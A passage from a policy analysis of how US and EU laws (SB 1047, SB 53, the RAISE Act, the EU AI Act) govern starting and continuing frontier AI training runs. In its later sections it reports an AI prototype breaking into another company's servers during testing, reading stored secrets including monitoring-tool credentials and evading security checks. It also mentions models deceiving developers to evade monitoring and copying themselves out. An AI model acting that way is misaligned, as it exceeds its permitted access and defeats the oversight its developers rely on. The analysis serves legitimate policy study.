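None of the 12 companies in METR's comparison is Chinese. The comparison covers policies METR had identified by December 2025, and a Chinese company could have internal rules or have published a policy since. Several Chinese companies train models close to the frontier, so an agreement among the 12 would leave out important competitors.

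### Rules that depend on competitors

Several of these policies become weaker when other companies are careless. Under Meta's version 1.1, a model had to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If two companies had models that could each help with the same attack, neither would be unique, so the rule might not stop either. In release decisions, Google considers whether other public models are as capable and have fewer safeguards.

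Google's general reason for this approach is similar to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Google writes that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It makes this point most strongly about a model that can automate research. It recommends level 4 security for such a model but emphasises that the whole industry must adopt it.

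A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, each with a 10% annual chance of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 27% (1 − 0.9^3). It falls to about 20% if only Google cuts its own figure to 1%, and to about 3% if all three companies do. Joint action is much better, but Google's effort alone still removes more than a quarter of the risk, so "only if" is too strong, even on assumptions that favour Google's view.

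The argument is weaker still for the first company to reach a new level of ability, because thieves cannot get such a model anywhere else. It also does not apply to damage that a company's own models do during training or testing. Google's safeguards did not affect the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI could probably have prevented on its own.

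## What the law requires before and during training

No American or European law written for frontier AI requires a company to get approval before starting a training run. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because a company may have to notify the European Commission of a large run while still planning it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety rules and do some reporting on internal use. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have set conditions for starting a run, but the governor vetoed it.

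### SB 1047's conditions for starting a run

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. A run slightly larger than the one in the earlier cost example would have qualified at $220 million, but not if chips had rented for less than about $1.25 an hour ($100 million ÷ 80 million chip-hours). Before training began, the developer had to:

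- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled
- adopt a safety protocol with a testing procedure and conditions for a full shutdown, specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it
- make senior staff responsible for compliance
- publish the protocol, with limited redactions, and give the state attorney general the full text on request
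- take reasonable care to adopt any other measures needed to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. It could not have gone ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. These duties would have covered internal deployment as well as release.

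No official had to approve a run, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, so a judge could in principle have stopped a run that began without the required protections. Fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $22 million and $66 million for the example run.

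An earlier draft of SB 1047, the March 2024 version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was stricter about starting a training run. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it had to add safeguards, and it could not start the run if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would still have judged the risk itself. Legislators removed the ban on starting such runs before they passed the bill.

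### The arguments over SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that a state that waited for concrete harm would act too late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) added that the required risk assessments largely matched what developers already claimed to do. It correctly denied that the bill created a licensing regime.

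Anthropic (2024) objected in July that a developer could not practically describe every test in reproducible detail before starting a run that might last several months. The June version of the bill had required "specific tests" that would be sufficient. The final bill required only a testing procedure, which largely met the objection.

Anthropic also wanted the state to hold companies liable for catastrophes that occurred instead of enforcing precautions in advance, because officials might be wrong about which precautions worked. That worry was fair in a young field, but liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more. In August, after amendments, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain and still disliked the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

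The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. ThePrint reported that OpenAI also preferred federal regulation. The duplication argument stopped applying five months after the Chamber's letter, when the main federal duty on training runs ended.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. This is a strong argument about rules for releasing a model, because by then the company can test what the model does. It is weaker for a rule about starting a training run, when the planned compute is one of the few things anyone can measure about the model.

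### The 2023 order to report planned runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs to the federal government. They had to report "ongoing or planned activities" related to training, including protections against sophisticated attackers (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report who held the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The default threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold covered one kind of small but dangerous model that SB 1047 missed.

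Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 50,000-chip cluster in the cost example peaks at about half that (50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14), so its owner would have had to report a large enough training run but not the cluster itself.

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the government could have learned of a training run before it began, but the order gave no one the power to refuse it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report each quarter on training planned for the following six months. It had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

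### Notice under the EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Unless the EU's AI Office grants an exemption, the provider must then assess and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These rules apply to companies whose models are deployed in the EU, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

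Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, companies allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

The two starting points can lead to very different notification dates. The example run of 10^26 FLOP passes 10^25 about a week after it starts, so a company that counted from that moment would send its notice three weeks into the run. A company that settled its compute budget six weeks before launch would have known then that the run would pass the threshold, so it would have to notify four weeks before launch. In either case, the company gives notice but does not have to wait for permission.

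The Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model on the market. The Act does not give it an explicit power to stop a training run.

### Who decides whether risk is acceptable

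The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a way to comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures to make them acceptable and assess the model again before proceeding. This rule covers continuing a training run as well as releasing a model. It could also affect whether a company starts a run, if the company already expects the new model to be unacceptably dangerous.

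The company itself decides whether to continue training, using criteria it has written. It must explain those criteria to the AI Office, which can question them, but no official has to agree before training continues. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, leaves approval for continued development to OpenAI.

The Code also calls for lighter tests during a model's life at points the company chooses, such as levels of training compute or stages of development. It requires security that protects against at least non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, compared with the one week OpenAI had to test GPT-4o.

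The Act binds OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, but signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The other four signed the safety chapter. A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest way of proving compliance.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the new bill, it drew on the lessons of SB 1047, and Newsom had appointed academics and industry experts to advise on AI governance. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

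| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Companies covered | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | The same |
| Stricter duties | For companies with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Published framework | The company must publish one and follow it | The same, in more detail |
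| Internal use | Covered by the framework, with regular summaries of risk assessments sent to the state | Similar |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Approval before a run | None | None |

A company can become subject to SB 53 on the first day of its first run of this size, but it has no deadline to meet that day for the run itself. A transparency report is due before the company deploys a new model, according to a California Legislature summary. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it need not describe how the company decides to start training.

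It must, however, explain how the company protects unreleased weights, including those of a model still in training. The state can fine a company that does not follow the security measures it has described.

California's SB 53 makes whatever a company promises in its framework enforceable, so a promise to review each training run before launch would become a legal duty. But companies choose what to include, and enforceability gives them a reason to leave out firm promises. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 requires. The executive vetoes over RL runs are in separate guidelines, so it is unclear whether California could fine OpenAI for ignoring a veto.

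The penalties are small compared with the cost of waiting. One idle week on the example cluster costs $23 million, so a $1 million fine equals the cost of a little over seven idle hours. The California Legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million while amending the bill. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit may worry a large company more than the fine.

### A research model that is never released

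Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a research model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never intends to release it. While a few researchers are testing the model's hacking skills, it breaks into another company's servers, much as an OpenAI prototype did in July 2026.

| Stage | SB 1047, had it become law | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the run | Security, shutdown and protocol duties | Probably none | No approval or notice; the company must follow its own framework |
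| Further training and tests | The same protections, reviewed annually | Probably none | The company must follow its framework |
| Wide use by staff | Risk assessment and safeguards; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Disputed | Framework must cover the risk; summaries of any assessments go to the state |
| The break-in | Report within 72 hours if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Probably none | Report within 15 days if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident |

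From 2027 the RAISE Act would reach the model in much the same way as SB 53, with the shorter deadline for incidents.

The European gap comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Next Web pointed out this gap in the case of OpenAI's prototype. A recital says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but a recital only helps interpret the law and cannot override the definition.

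Wide internal use is harder to classify. The same recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If staff relied on the research model to run a commercial chatbot, the Commission would have a better argument that the Act applied.

SB 53 applies whether or not a model has been released, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, and evaded automated security checks. A lawyer could reasonably argue either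 way about whether that was the kind of deception the law covers.

The reporting deadline would also depend on the date of discovery. If what OpenAI observed on about 26 May had counted as a reportable incident, the report would have been due around 10 June, the day before OpenAI started training the "highly persistent" model. That early behaviour probably didn't meet the definition, and even with a report, the state office that receives them could not have stopped the run. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the incident, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

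SB 53 could still help an employee who objects to a run. It protects staff who assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The danger does not have to come from a released model, so they could report it to the state attorney general before training starts, though the law gives the attorney general no express power to halt the run.

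### Government access in the United States

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability.

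A developer can also ask whether a model still "under development" qualifies, so officials might see one during training. But the order bars using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence or permit, explicitly including one for development. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary structure leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The bill it cites as an example of a mandatory alternative would require evaluation before deployment, not before training.

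In practice, the government has gone beyond voluntary cooperation. The Brennan Center (2026) reported that less than two weeks after the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised officials for using export controls on a model already in use, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expressed doubt that export rules suited the case.

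Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. That is plausible for model releases, since a company that refuses access now knows the government may restrict its model. There is no public sign that officials have used the same pressure to decide whether a training run may start. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing or new law.

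### Investigations so far

No regulator is publicly known to have challenged a company's decision to start or continue a training run. The closest examples are Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI and the demand by 15 states that it preserve its documents, but both came in response to the Hugging Face break-in.
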